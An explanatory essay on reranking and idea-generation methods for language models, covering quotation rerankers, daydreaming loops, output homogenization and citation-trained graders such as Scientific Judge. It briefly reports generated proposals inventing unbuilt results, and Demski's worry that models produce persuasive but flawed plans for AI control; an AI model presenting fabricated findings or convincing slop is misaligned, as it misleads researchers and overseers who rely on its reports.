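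Later chatbots still sampled and reranked replies, but some changed the scoring method. *Alquist 4.0* (2021) describes a chatbot that sampled several replies from DialoGPT and chose among them with trained rankers. One predicted which reply would get the most upvotes on Reddit, and another predicted which would start the longest thread. Others estimated whether a reply was relevant and whether a person had written it. These rankers can detect qualities that a backward probability misses, such as humour, but upvotes don't guarantee accuracy either. *Think Twice* (2023) still used the mutual-information score to reduce meaningless replies from DialoGPT, before a second stage rewrote the chosen replies to suit the emotion of the conversation.

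### Quotations that are "unexpected yet rational"

*What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026) describes a more recent reranker that scores surprise as well as content. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues built it into NovelQR, a program that suggests quotations for a passage someone is writing. They wanted quotations that seem odd at first and then make sense, which they call "unexpected yet rational".

The program first narrows down a database of about 32,000 Chinese and English quotations. A language model has already written a short explanation of what each quotation means and labelled its themes and values. The program explains and labels a new passage in the same way, retrieves the 50 quotations whose explanations are closest in meaning, and removes those whose labels don't match. On average, about 18 are left for the reranker.

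The reranker then measures novelty by running a language model over each quotation twice, once on its own and once after the passage. For each token, it calculates:

log p(token | earlier tokens) − log p(token | passage and earlier tokens)

The result is positive if the passage makes the token harder to predict. Summed over a whole quotation, these differences give log p(T) − log p(T|S), which is the 2015 mutual-information score at λ = 1 with its sign reversed. NovelQR therefore rewards quotations that the passage makes less probable, while Li and colleagues rewarded replies that the message made more probable. On its own, NovelQR's measure would favour quotations unrelated to the passage, so it makes sense only because the earlier steps have already removed most of them.

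### Why plain surprisal misleads

The simplest novelty score, the average surprisal of a quotation's tokens after the passage, underrates famous quotations because they become predictable partway through. "Genius is one percent" may be an unexpected way to continue a passage, but a language model can then complete the saying with near certainty, and the long, predictable ending lowers the average. Zhang and colleagues call this continuation bias. It made a classical Chinese line about moonlight look less novel than much plainer sentences.

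Averaging only the first five tokens avoids the predictable ending but misses any surprise that comes later. Their solution is to find the tokens where predictability changes abruptly, which they call novelty tokens, and give those the most weight. The steps are:

1. Calculate each token's perplexity, without the passage. For a single token, this is 1 divided by its probability, so a token with a 1-in-50 chance has a perplexity of 50.
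2. Take the change in perplexity from each token to the next, and then the change in that change.
3. Ignore the sign, compress large values with a logarithm, and rescale the results into weights that sum to 1.

Suppose a ten-token quotation has perplexities of 20, 50, 3 and then 1 for the remaining seven tokens. The second to fifth tokens get weights of about 27%, 34%, 30% and 9%, and the others get zero. If the passage lowers the log-probability of the second token by 2 and the third by 1, and leaves the others unchanged, a plain average gives a novelty of 0.3. The weighted average gives 0.88, and would stay the same if the predictable ending were twice as long.

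Oddly, the method as the paper describes it always gives the first token zero weight, even if that token is the most surprising. In the example, much of the weight also goes to tokens just after the surprise, where the text has already become predictable. The method is a heuristic for finding turning points, and experiments would have to show whether it works.

### Mixing novelty with popularity and fit

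NovelQR's final score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.70 × novelty + 0.20 × popularity + 0.10 × semantic match

Popularity is the number of web pages on which Bing finds the exact quotation, scaled to between 0 and 1. It stops the program from treating a quotation as novel merely because it is obscure. Across 200 quotations, popularity correlated at about 0.73 with how familiar people found them. Semantic match is how similar the quotation and the passage are in meaning, also from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't limit novelty to this range, so the three weights don't directly show how much each part affects the ranking.

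To test the program, three annotators read 100 passages from reports, news and student essays. For each passage, they marked up to three suitable quotations out of 50. The hit rate in the table is the share of passages for which the program's top five included at least one of their choices. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated novelty and fit from 1 to 5. Its ratings correlated at more than 0.79 with those of three literature experts on a sample of 500.

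| How the program reranked | Novelty | Fit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 3.40 | 4.55 | 55% |
| Average surprisal as the novelty term | 3.66 | 4.31 | 55% |
| Surprisal weighted towards novelty tokens | 3.73 | 4.39 | 62% |
| Difference in log-probability, all tokens equal | 3.66 | 4.45 | 63% |
| Difference in log-probability, first five tokens | 3.68 | 4.48 | 65% |
| A GPT model prompted to rerank | 3.75 | 4.50 | 66% |
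| NovelQR | 3.81 | 4.50 | 70% |

Reranking by plain surprisal made the suggestions more novel but less fitting, and it picked out the annotators' choices no more often than using no reranking. Weighting the tokens and comparing the probabilities with and without the passage both helped. Prompting a general model came close to the full method, with hits on four fewer passages.

Removing popularity also lowered the hit rate, from 70% to 66%, and even the novelty rating, from 3.82 to 3.70. Some of the quotations that were most surprising under the language model evidently didn't get high novelty ratings from GPT-4o.

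The gain varied by dataset. On an older set of 100 passages, mostly literary and philosophical, reranking raised novelty by 0.10 and lowered fit by 0.10. On another set, drawn from books, interviews and forums, it raised both ratings.

In a separate experiment, 100 people compared NovelQR's suggestions with those of older programs and chose NovelQR's 78% of the time. But those programs also retrieve their candidates differently, so the result doesn't show how much of the preference was due to reranking for novelty. Retrieving by meaning instead of wording raised the fit rating from 3.99 to 4.55 before any reranking.

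### How much surprise writers want

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 964 people about what makes a good quotation. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents rated the importance of appropriateness at 9.1 and of novelty at 7.4. Between two equally fitting quotations, 58% leaned towards the less common one and 17% towards the familiar one. Between a fitting cliché and a novel but slightly forced quotation, 62% leaned towards the cliché and 12% towards the novel one.

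Preferences also depended on the kind of writing. On a scale from 1 (strong preference for safe quotations) to 5 (strong preference for novel ones), fiction scored 4.4, academic papers 3.6 and medical information 2.0. This fits the argument that the value of a non-obvious answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A single set of weights can't suit all these uses, and the paper suggests letting writing assistants adjust the weights.

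When 100 participants had to fill a gap in a passage, they chose an unexpected but fitting quotation 67% of the time, a cliché 18% and a surprising but ill-fitting quotation 15%. The experimenters had checked the fit themselves, but a reranker has to do this without help.

Quotations are an easier case than answers to questions. NovelQR picks from a database, so it can't invent a saying the way the 2015 chatbot invented an age. A quotation can also be apt without being true. "Fit" in these experiments means that a quotation suits the passage, and nobody checked whether it is true.

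### Measuring the conflict between surprise and usefulness

The survey respondents wanted both novelty and fit, but answers with more of one tend to have less of the other. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, measured this with the Alternative Uses Test, a standard psychology test that asks for unusual uses of a common object such as a brick. Six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters generated the uses, and people rated each from 0 to 100 for originality, surprise and usefulness. Among answers from the unmodified models, usefulness correlated at −0.49 with originality and −0.64 with surprise.

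These are strong enough to harm a reranker that selects for surprise alone. If the relationship is linear and the ratings follow a bell curve, the most surprising of four candidates will be about 0.66 standard deviations less useful than average. The most surprising of 16 will be about 1.13 below average, so drawing more candidates makes the expected result worse.

Even with these correlations, and on the same assumptions, about 17% of answers would be above the median for both originality and usefulness, compared with 25% if the two were unrelated. For surprise and usefulness, the figure would be 14%. A reranker could look for these answers by scoring both qualities. The figures are rough because the correlations pool answers from different models about different objects and may not hold among candidates for a single question. Usefulness is also different from truth, since turning a book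 into a percussion instrument is impractical but isn't a false claim.

CreativityNeuro changes a model's weights instead of reranking its answers. It finds the weights that are most active on prompts like "Surprise me" but not on prompts like "Be precise", and strengthens them. People rated the altered models' answers as more original and surprising, but less useful. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge also fell by an average of 3.13 percentage points. When Schapiro and colleagues tried to protect the weights involved in answering those questions, accuracy fell by a further 0.71 points. A reranker doesn't change the model's weights, so it avoids this particular loss of accuracy, although it can still choose the wrong candidate.

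### Checking relevance before scoring novelty

One way to handle the conflict is to count novelty only in answers that meet a minimum of relevance. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) shows why some such minimum is necessary. It examines the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible and scores the average distance between their meanings. Nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database scored higher than every language model tested.

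Their replacement adds a cue word, and each of the ten nouns must relate to it while still differing from the others. A model's novelty score counts only if its words are, on average, significantly closer to the cue than random words. The test used 539 cues. Smaller, faster models generally got the highest novelty scores, while larger models gave words that were closer to the cue and less varied.

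Every model passed the relevance check, so it had no effect on the ranking. Random words are a low standard to beat, and Nakajima and colleagues apply the check to a model's average over all cues, so a model could pass while giving some irrelevant answers. To be useful in best-of-n, the check would have to apply to each candidate separately.

It would also have to test more than association. For the cue "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave "harmony" and "coalition", but also "fragmentation" and "separation". Because opposites are closely related in meaning, measuring relatedness does little to distinguish a claim from its denial. All four answers about stale bread would pass a relatedness test, including the two that recommend the fridge.

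## Proposals to generate many ideas and keep only the insightful ones

The rerankers for chatbots and quotations choose a response to something a person has written. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposed a program that would instead combine random facts in the background, without being asked a question. A critic would keep the few combinations worth having.

Gwern wanted to explain why models that knew so much had yet to make a major discovery. That premise is out of date, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. Gwern suggests that models are limited because they don't keep learning after training and think only when prompted, whereas people often have ideas when their minds are idle.

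### The daydreaming loop

The loop has four steps:

1. The program draws two items at random from a store of facts.
2. A generator, which is a prompted language model, looks for a non-obvious link between them. The prompt suggests asking whether the two are analogous, whether they solve a similar problem in different fields, or whether they contradict each other.
3. A critic, which is another prompted model, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
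4. The program adds the ideas that score well to the store, where later draws can combine them with other items.

The critic does the same job as a reranker's grader, but the loop keeps every idea above some standard instead of only the best one. Gwern offered the prompts as illustrations and didn't report testing them. The three criteria don't include truth, so an idea based on a false premise can still score well for coherence if its reasoning is logical.

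Gwern gives two main reasons to expect the loop to work. First, judging is often easier than creating. For example, more people can laugh at a pun than can come up with it. Second, good ideas make further ideas possible. A store of 1,000 items contains 499,500 pairs, and each new item adds at least 1,000 more. The loop can also combine three items in two steps, if one of the pairs is interesting enough to save.

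Most pairs yield no useful idea, and Gwern calls the cost of searching through them the "daydreaming tax". Gwern guesses from the human example that daydreaming might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, but also says a good solution might cost 100 times as much per task. Restricting the search to topics the user cares about would save money but might miss the most valuable links, which could be between distant subjects. Gwern therefore expects few ordinary users to pay for daydreaming. AI companies might pay for it and train small, cheap models on the results.

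### Why so much depends on the critic

Suppose the generator produces 1,000 ideas, of which 5 are good, and the critic passes 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. The critic then keeps 4 good ideas and about 50 bad ones, so only about 7% of the ideas it keeps are good.

| Critic | Good ideas kept | Bad ideas kept | Share of survivors that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 80% of good, 5% of bad | 4 | 50 | 7% |
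| Passes 100% of good, 5% of bad | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Passes 80% of good, 1% of bad | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Two critics in a row, each passing 80% and 5% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 56% |

Recognising every good idea barely helps. Rejecting more of the bad ones helps a great deal, because there are 199 of them for every good one. In terms of odds:

odds that a survivor is good = (good ideas ÷ bad ideas) × (pass rate for good ÷ pass rate for bad)

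The first critic multiplies the odds that an idea is good by 16, and the third multiplies them by 80. For half of the surviving ideas to be good, a critic that passes 80% of good ideas could pass only 0.4% of bad ones.

The last row assumes that the two critics make independent mistakes. If both accept the same impressive-sounding nonsense, the second adds little. A better generator would help too. If 50 of the 1,000 ideas were good, 46% of the ideas the first critic kept would be good. But a generator that combines facts at random will almost inevitably have a low hit rate.

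A weak critic also undermines the argument that ideas build on each other. If 7% of the saved ideas are good, fewer than one in 100 pairs will contain two good ideas. The loop would then spend much of its time building on bad ideas. Gwern raises the related worry that the search is "dangerously self-adversarial" and asks whether ideas need outside review before the program saves them.

### What happened when people built such loops

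The evidence from hobbyists is anecdotal. One hobbyist built a machine that took a problem such as climate change, generated three possible solutions and picked the most interesting. It then generated three variations on that one, picked again, and continued for ten rounds. The machine never produced an idea its builder thought was great. The builder mainly blamed the model's judgment, but suspected that the ideas it chose from were also poor.

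The design makes mistakes hard to undo, because every later idea builds on the first pick. A program that chose the best of three 80% of the time would make ten correct choices in a row only 11% of the time. Scoring 30 unrelated ideas together would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't allow a promising idea to be refined.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke built something closer to Gwern's loop, using several leading models of 2025. He reports in *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas* that the models often made vague connections. Given touch screens and the underground networks of fungi, for example, they might propose a touch screen that "leverages" such a network, without explaining how. Using only facts about mechanisms helped, as did giving the program a specific problem.

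Even drawing random facts was difficult, because the model kept returning the same small set for the same prompt. Goedecke eventually asked for twenty facts about one discipline after another and combined the lists. Adding poetry and prose to the prompt, to imitate a wandering mind, made no noticeable difference.

Goedecke's first version produced ideas on any subject, and Goedecke often couldn't tell whether they were good. Once the program worked on a problem Goedecke knew well, the valuable ideas were obvious, so the final critic was in effect a human expert. The program produced "a few genuinely novel ideas" that seemed promising, but Goedecke didn't count the failures or test the ideas, and "novel" here means new to one person.

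### ReMIND

Sato (2026), in *ReMIND*, ran a more systematic experiment. The program starts with a pair of concepts and works in four stages named after sleep:

- **Wake:** a model answers a prompt about the two concepts at temperature 0, to give a conventional baseline.
- **Dream:** a model answers the same prompt at a temperature of up to 10, which makes unlikely words far more common.
- **Judge:** a model scores the dream's consistency from 1 to 5 and summarises its most novel idea in one sentence, if it finds one.
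- **Rewake:** if the consistency score is at least 4 and there is an idea, the first model writes it up at temperature 0.

Unlike Gwern's loop, ReMIND doesn't draw its concepts at random or store its results. Sato tried 19 combinations of four open models on three pairs of concepts, with 135 high-temperature runs for each combination on each pair. GPT-5.2 then rated the novelty of the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how much the average rating changed from the baseline to the final answer.

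| Models used | Time and space | Periodic table and tarot | Aperiodic tiling and craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 19 combinations | +0.44 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Nemotron (wake), Qwen (dream), gpt-oss (judge) | +1.60 | +0.56 | +0.47 |
| gpt-oss throughout | +0.35 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Qwen throughout | +0.25 | +0.46 | −0.09 |
| Nemotron throughout | +0.25 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Gemma throughout | −0.32 | −0.26 | −0.43 |

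The gain of 1.60 is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only the 11 of 135 runs that passed the judge, and Nemotron's baseline answers had scored unusually low, at 2.31. The final answers averaged 3.91, and a combination that began with Qwen scored only slightly lower, at 3.86, from a baseline of 3.33. Sato suggests that the tiling prompt produced no average gain because its baseline answers were already fairly novel.

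The judge did little to reject nonsense. It gave most dreams the top score for consistency, and when a run failed, it was usually because the judge found no novel idea. In one run at temperature 10, the word "pulley" appeared in an otherwise ordinary passage about relativity. The judge picked out the claim that time "acts as a pulley" that rotates paths through space. The first model expanded this into a confidently worded theory, and GPT-5.2 raised its novelty rating from 3 to 5.

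Another answer that scored 5 proposed tiles with raised knots and stitches along their edges, so that only permitted neighbours would fit together. A person could make these tiles and test them. The novelty score doesn't distinguish this idea from the pulley, and no human rated either. Sato acknowledges that using one language model to rate the others may be circular.

### Why the candidates resemble each other

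The base-rate calculation assumed 1,000 different ideas. If the 1,000 samples express only 50 distinct ideas, each with a 0.5% chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good falls from 99% to 22%, and even a perfect critic can't raise it.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured this repetition on 100 open-ended requests people had made to chatbots. Each model answered each request 50 times, and a program compared the answers' meanings on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2 and identical ones score 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced an identical motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."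 These results suggest that drawing candidates from several models may add less variety than a developer would hope.

However, two answers with a similarity of 0.8 don't always share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found that pairs expressing different ideas in reply to the same request typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original answers passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but less than the raw scores suggest. Nobody knows how this compares with repetition in human answers. The researchers tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of those they received.

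One explanation for the repetition is that the people who rate answers prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They model the score r that a person gives to answer y as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log P_base(y | x) + noise

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, P_base is its probability under a model that has only learned to predict text, and α is the strength of the bias. To estimate α, the researchers compared helpfulness ratings within 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. The more probable answer tended to be rated more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Some of this effect may not be bias, since conventional wording can be easier to follow and therefore more helpful.

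Training on these ratings exaggerates the preference. If a group of answers are equally good, the trained model gives each one a probability proportional to:

P_base(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

β measures how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. The effect is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. For example, take three equally good jokes with base probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At γ = 2 they become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at γ = 5 the first joke takes 97%.

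The same bias could affect the critic. A reward model trained on these ratings would score unfamiliar ideas lower, so a daydreaming loop that used one as its critic might lose unusual ideas twice.

Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, because it operates through preference training and some models lose variety before that. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. But *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites other research in which both stages reduced it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found both patterns in the Olmo 3 family. In the version trained to reason at length, variety had already collapsed after training on example answers, while the version trained to follow instructions kept more variety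 until preference training. The paper attributes the collapse partly to examples that came from only one or two other models, and recommends drawing them from several models with different training.

### Asking for a list

A user can get more varied answers without retraining the model. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several answers with their probabilities, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A model asked for a single joke tends to give its most likely one, but this prompt is supposed to make it reproduce the range of jokes in its training data. The table shows average diversity on a scale from 0 to 100.

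| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers at a time | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Much of the improvement comes from asking for a list, especially for jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human raters gave pairs of jokes 1.83 when the jokes were requested one at a time, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities was no better overall than asking for all the answers the model could think of. When GPT-4o gave 100 answers to simple questions, asking for probabilities lowered the share of possible answers covered from 92.8% to 87.2%, though a small Llama model improved slightly.

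A reranker could use either kind of list if a program splits it and scores each item separately. More variety doesn't make the average idea better, so the critic still has to find the good ones.

### Plausible slop and coherent beliefs

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski (2025) argues for improving the generator instead, by making models' beliefs more coherent so that they produce less "slop", meaning work that looks good but turns out to be wrong. When Demski asked models of the time for new mathematical proofs, they often wrote something plausible that assumed the conclusion in one of its steps. Mistakes by newer models took longer to find, which Demski saw as a sign that the models were becoming more convincing faster than they were becoming more correct. Models have since improved greatly at proofs, and software can now check many of them, but most ideas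 have no equivalent test.

Demski was writing about the use of AI in safety research, where a company might accept a plausible but flawed plan for controlling a more powerful system. The argument also applies to idea filters. If a generator makes its bad ideas persuasive, the critic will pass a larger share of them, and this share had the worst effect on the result of the base-rate calculation.

Demski uses "coherence" to mean that a model uses what it knows in every context where it is relevant, follows its reasons to a conclusion instead of inventing reasons for one, and recognises the limits of its knowledge. Recognising those limits is hard for current models because their probabilities combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about how to phrase them. Surprisal is a flawed measure of insight for the same reason. Demski hopes that logical induction, a mathematical theory for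 assigning probabilities to unproved statements, could help, but calls the whole proposal conjectural.

One commenter replied that AI that produces slop is AI that doesn't work very well, so if its safety ideas only sound good, its ideas for making AI more powerful should fail too. Demski answered that people can quickly test whether a change improves a model's performance and discard the failures, while long-term effects are much harder to check. The dangerous ideas are the ones that appear to work at first. Similarly, Gwern's loop could work with a weak critic if its ideas were quick to test, but not if people needed years to find out which were wrong.

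The commenter also doubted that slop was worse than other failures, because a company determined to build a dangerous system would go ahead whether its AI gave a bad plan or said "I don't know". Demski thinks an honest "I don't know" is much better, but concedes that this depends on whether the company is willing to listen.

A reader defending Demski's position argued that, by default, AI will become useful for safety research at about the same time as it becomes dangerous. Speeding up the useful abilities now, the reader said, would give researchers more time to prepare, even if the dangerous ones also arrived sooner. The reply was that these may be the same abilities, that a technique that brings both forward by one day is a bad idea, and that researchers should instead look for techniques that help safety research without removing the main obstacles to dangerous AI.

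## A grader trained on citations: Scientific Judge

A critic for research ideas would be easier to trust if it had learned from how earlier ideas turned out, and citations are the largest record of that. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a grader, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers has more citations, then used it to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. They define "scientific taste" as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and long-term impact as a paper's expected total number of citations.

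### Turning citations into preferences

Raw citation counts favour older papers and busier fields. Tong and colleagues therefore compared papers only with others from the same subfield and about the same date. They drew on 2.1 million papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. For example, they would exclude a pair with 100 and 75 citations because the gap is only 25%. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

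The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, writes out its reasoning and answers A or B. For each pair, the training program samples eight responses and gives each a reward of 1 if the answer matches the citation counts and 0 if it doesn't. It then makes responses that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less so. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that pair. The reward depends only on the final letter, so a right answer gets full reward even if the reasoning behind it is bad.

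### How well the judge predicts citations

The main test used 1,000 new pairs in which one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. The judge evaluated each pair in both orders and had to be right both times for the pair to count as correct. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The table shows accuracy in per cent for judges with 30 billion and 4 billion parameters.

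| Model | Computer science | Mathematics | Physics | Other fields | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Judge, 30B | 83.5 | 89.7 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| The same model before training | 73.4 | 79.9 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 69.7 |
| Scientific Judge, 4B | 78.6 | 82.8 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| The same model before training | 58.1 | 71.1 | 51.8 | 55.8 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87.5 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 81.6 |

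The larger judge led OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking by 11 pairs out of 1,000, too few to show that it is better. GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science. Still, training brought a fairly small open model level with a leading general-purpose one.

Some of this accuracy could be hindsight, because a language model may have read about a paper's later success. In one pair from 2010, the judge favoured a particle-physics method partly because it "has become a standard tool". Tong and colleagues therefore also tested on papers from 2025, which postdate the training pairs. The 30B judge scored 83.1%. On the 194 pairs that appeared after its base model's release, it scored 81.4%, up from 69.6% before training, so hindsight can't explain the improvement.

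The judge also did better than its untrained version on other fields and other measures of success:

| Test of the 30B judge | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of 2025 papers | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Main test, after training on computer science only | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |

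The peer-review result is less impressive than it looks because the test was easy. It compared machine-learning conference submissions rated in the top tenth with those rated in the bottom tenth, and the median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The biology gain came to only nine pairs. Training on computer science alone raised accuracy in physics to 70.9%, well below the 81.2% reached after training on all fields.

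Tong and colleagues tested whether the judge had merely learned to recognise famous researchers' work or popular topics. They assembled 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these sets, so neither explanation accounts for the whole gain. The match on authors was loose, though, since two papers that share one author can have very different co-authors.

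A reranker would face harder choices than these, because ideas that one model proposes in reply to one prompt probably differ much less in quality than two papers whose citation counts differ by a factor of two or more. The judge is likely to be less accurate on such ideas, and nobody can measure its accuracy until someone publishes them.

### From win rates to rewards

Scientific Thinker receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up study, also as a title and abstract. Since no proposal is the correct one, Tong and colleagues had the judge compare the Thinker's ideas with one another. The Thinker generates a group of G ideas for the same paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is its share of wins:

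reward of idea i = (number of ideas that i beats) / (G − 1)

Four ideas need six comparisons. Suppose the judge prefers P to all the others, Q to R and S, and R to S.

| Idea | Beats | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| P | Q, R, S | 3/3 = 1 |
| Q | R, S | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| R | S | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| S | none | 0/3 = 0 |

Training then makes ideas like P and Q more probable and ideas like R and S less probable. The judge's preferences need not form a consistent order. If the judge had preferred S to Q, then Q, R and S would each have one win and a reward of 0.33. In the experiments, the Thinker generated eight ideas at a time, which took 28 comparisons per set.

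Because every comparison has exactly one winner, the rewards in a group always average one half. Four worthless ideas therefore get the same total reward as four excellent ones, and the best of the worthless ideas can get the maximum. The same tournament could work as a best-of-n reranker, but it would always produce a winner, even when it would be better to return nothing.

### Who graded Scientific Thinker

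Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on whether each of the Thinker's ideas was better than one from the model it was trained from. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. Each test covered 200 papers. No people graded the ideas or carried them out.

| Thinker | Grader that supplied the rewards | Win rate, papers from the training months | Win rate, later papers |
|---|---|---|---|
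| 30B | Scientific Judge, 4B | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| 30B | The 4B model without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| 4B | Scientific Judge, 4B | 76.5% | 76.0% |

Even the 30B Thinker learned from the 4B judge rather than the more accurate 30B one. Most of its gain didn't depend on citation data. On papers from the training months, it rose 23 points above 50% with a grader that had never trained on citations, and 31.5 points above with the 4B judge.

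The three voters were separate models from the judge, but they received the same prompt the judge had used during training, which was to pick the paper with the higher citation count from a pair. If the Thinker had learned to write abstracts that merely look citable, the voters could have picked those abstracts for the same reason the judge did. Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that its majority vote was right on 84.4% of their benchmark's pairs. However, that accuracy was measured on finished papers, not on proposals like the Thinker's.

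The 30B Thinker also competed against the three models that voted on the ideas. It won 61.0% of comparisons with GPT-5.2, 58.5% with GLM-5 and 43.0% with Gemini 3 Pro. Each of these models helped judge its own ideas, so any bias towards its own writing would have counted against the Thinker.

A more basic problem was that the Thinker made up results in its proposals. The prompt asked for an abstract like those of typical academic papers, which usually report results. One proposal described MarketFlow, a system that would adapt to live financial markets, and included the claim that it "reduces reasoning errors compared to static models", although nobody had built it. All three voters preferred this proposal to the untrained model's idea. The untrained model had also invented results, so this example doesn't show that training made fabrication worse, but nothing in the reward discouraged it.

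### Learning from bands of impact

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, argue that a judge trained on pairs of abstracts may respond to the phrasing of results or the popularity of a topic. They instead had a language model extract a research goal and idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. They sorted the papers into five bands by citations per year, from below about 0.3 to 40 or more, and trained a reward model to predict the band from the goal and idea.

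The reward model chose the right band 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5, and was within one band 90.6% of the time. But each goal came from the same paper as its idea, so the model could have done well partly by learning which goals were popular. This matters less when the model ranks several ideas for the same goal.

To avoid circularity, Kale and colleagues trained the reward model on one half of the papers and the idea generator on the other. They also kept the reward model out of the final evaluation, in which three OpenAI models judged whether each generated idea was impactful compared with the idea researchers had published for the same goal. The table shows the share of generated ideas judged impactful.

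| Evaluator | Before training | Trained to imitate published ideas | Then trained with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three evaluators rated the generator trained with the reward model higher, which is better evidence than one model's ratings. But their estimates of how many ideas were impactful differed so much that the percentages mean little on their own. Comparing proposals with a published idea also didn't keep out invented findings. One winning proposal, for detecting fake faces, claimed "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" for a system that hadn't been built.

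### Rewarding the insight a later paper reached

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on the content of later papers instead of their popularity. The model reads summaries of two papers and tries to state the main insight of a later paper that built on both. A language model then scores the answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real insight. For example, if one paper covered neural networks that choose promising moves and the other covered learning through self-play, a good answer would describe something like AlphaGo, the program that combined the two to master the board game Go.

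A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 10,335 examples from computational linguistics and tested on 7,504 later papers from eight fields. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the rewards, and Gemini 3 Pro, also from Google, graded the test. The trained model scored 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the same task, and 34% higher when neither source paper had appeared in training. Qwen3-14B, a grader from another company, also ranked the trained model first.

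The human studies were small. Two doctoral students rated 60 insights for similarity to the real ones, and their average ratings correlated at 0.76 with the language model's. They judged the trained model's insight closer to the real one in 89.7% of comparisons with the untrained model. Human raters also found the trained model's insights clearer. Scientific Judge, which was not used to train that model, chose its insights 68% of the time. None of these comparisons measured whether the insights were true or non-obvious.

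This reward is harder to earn with empty but impressive writing, because the answer has to match a particular idea. But a better idea that nobody published would score badly. When several later papers built on the same two sources, He-Yueya and colleagues kept the insight from the most cited one, so popularity still influenced the target. Computing the score also requires a later paper to compare with, so it can be used to train a generator but not to rerank ideas that are new today.

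### Highly cited papers can be wrong

*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that researchers choose citations mainly to persuade their readers, and only secondarily for relevance and validity. It notes that Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, thought citations reflect a source's usefulness rather than its quality.

Replication studies, which repeat an experiment to see whether the result holds up, allow a more direct test. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) examined 80 papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals. The papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure. Experts betting on the outcomes beforehand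 had predicted fairly well which studies would fail, so Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals may apply lower standards to interesting results, though their data can't test that explanation.

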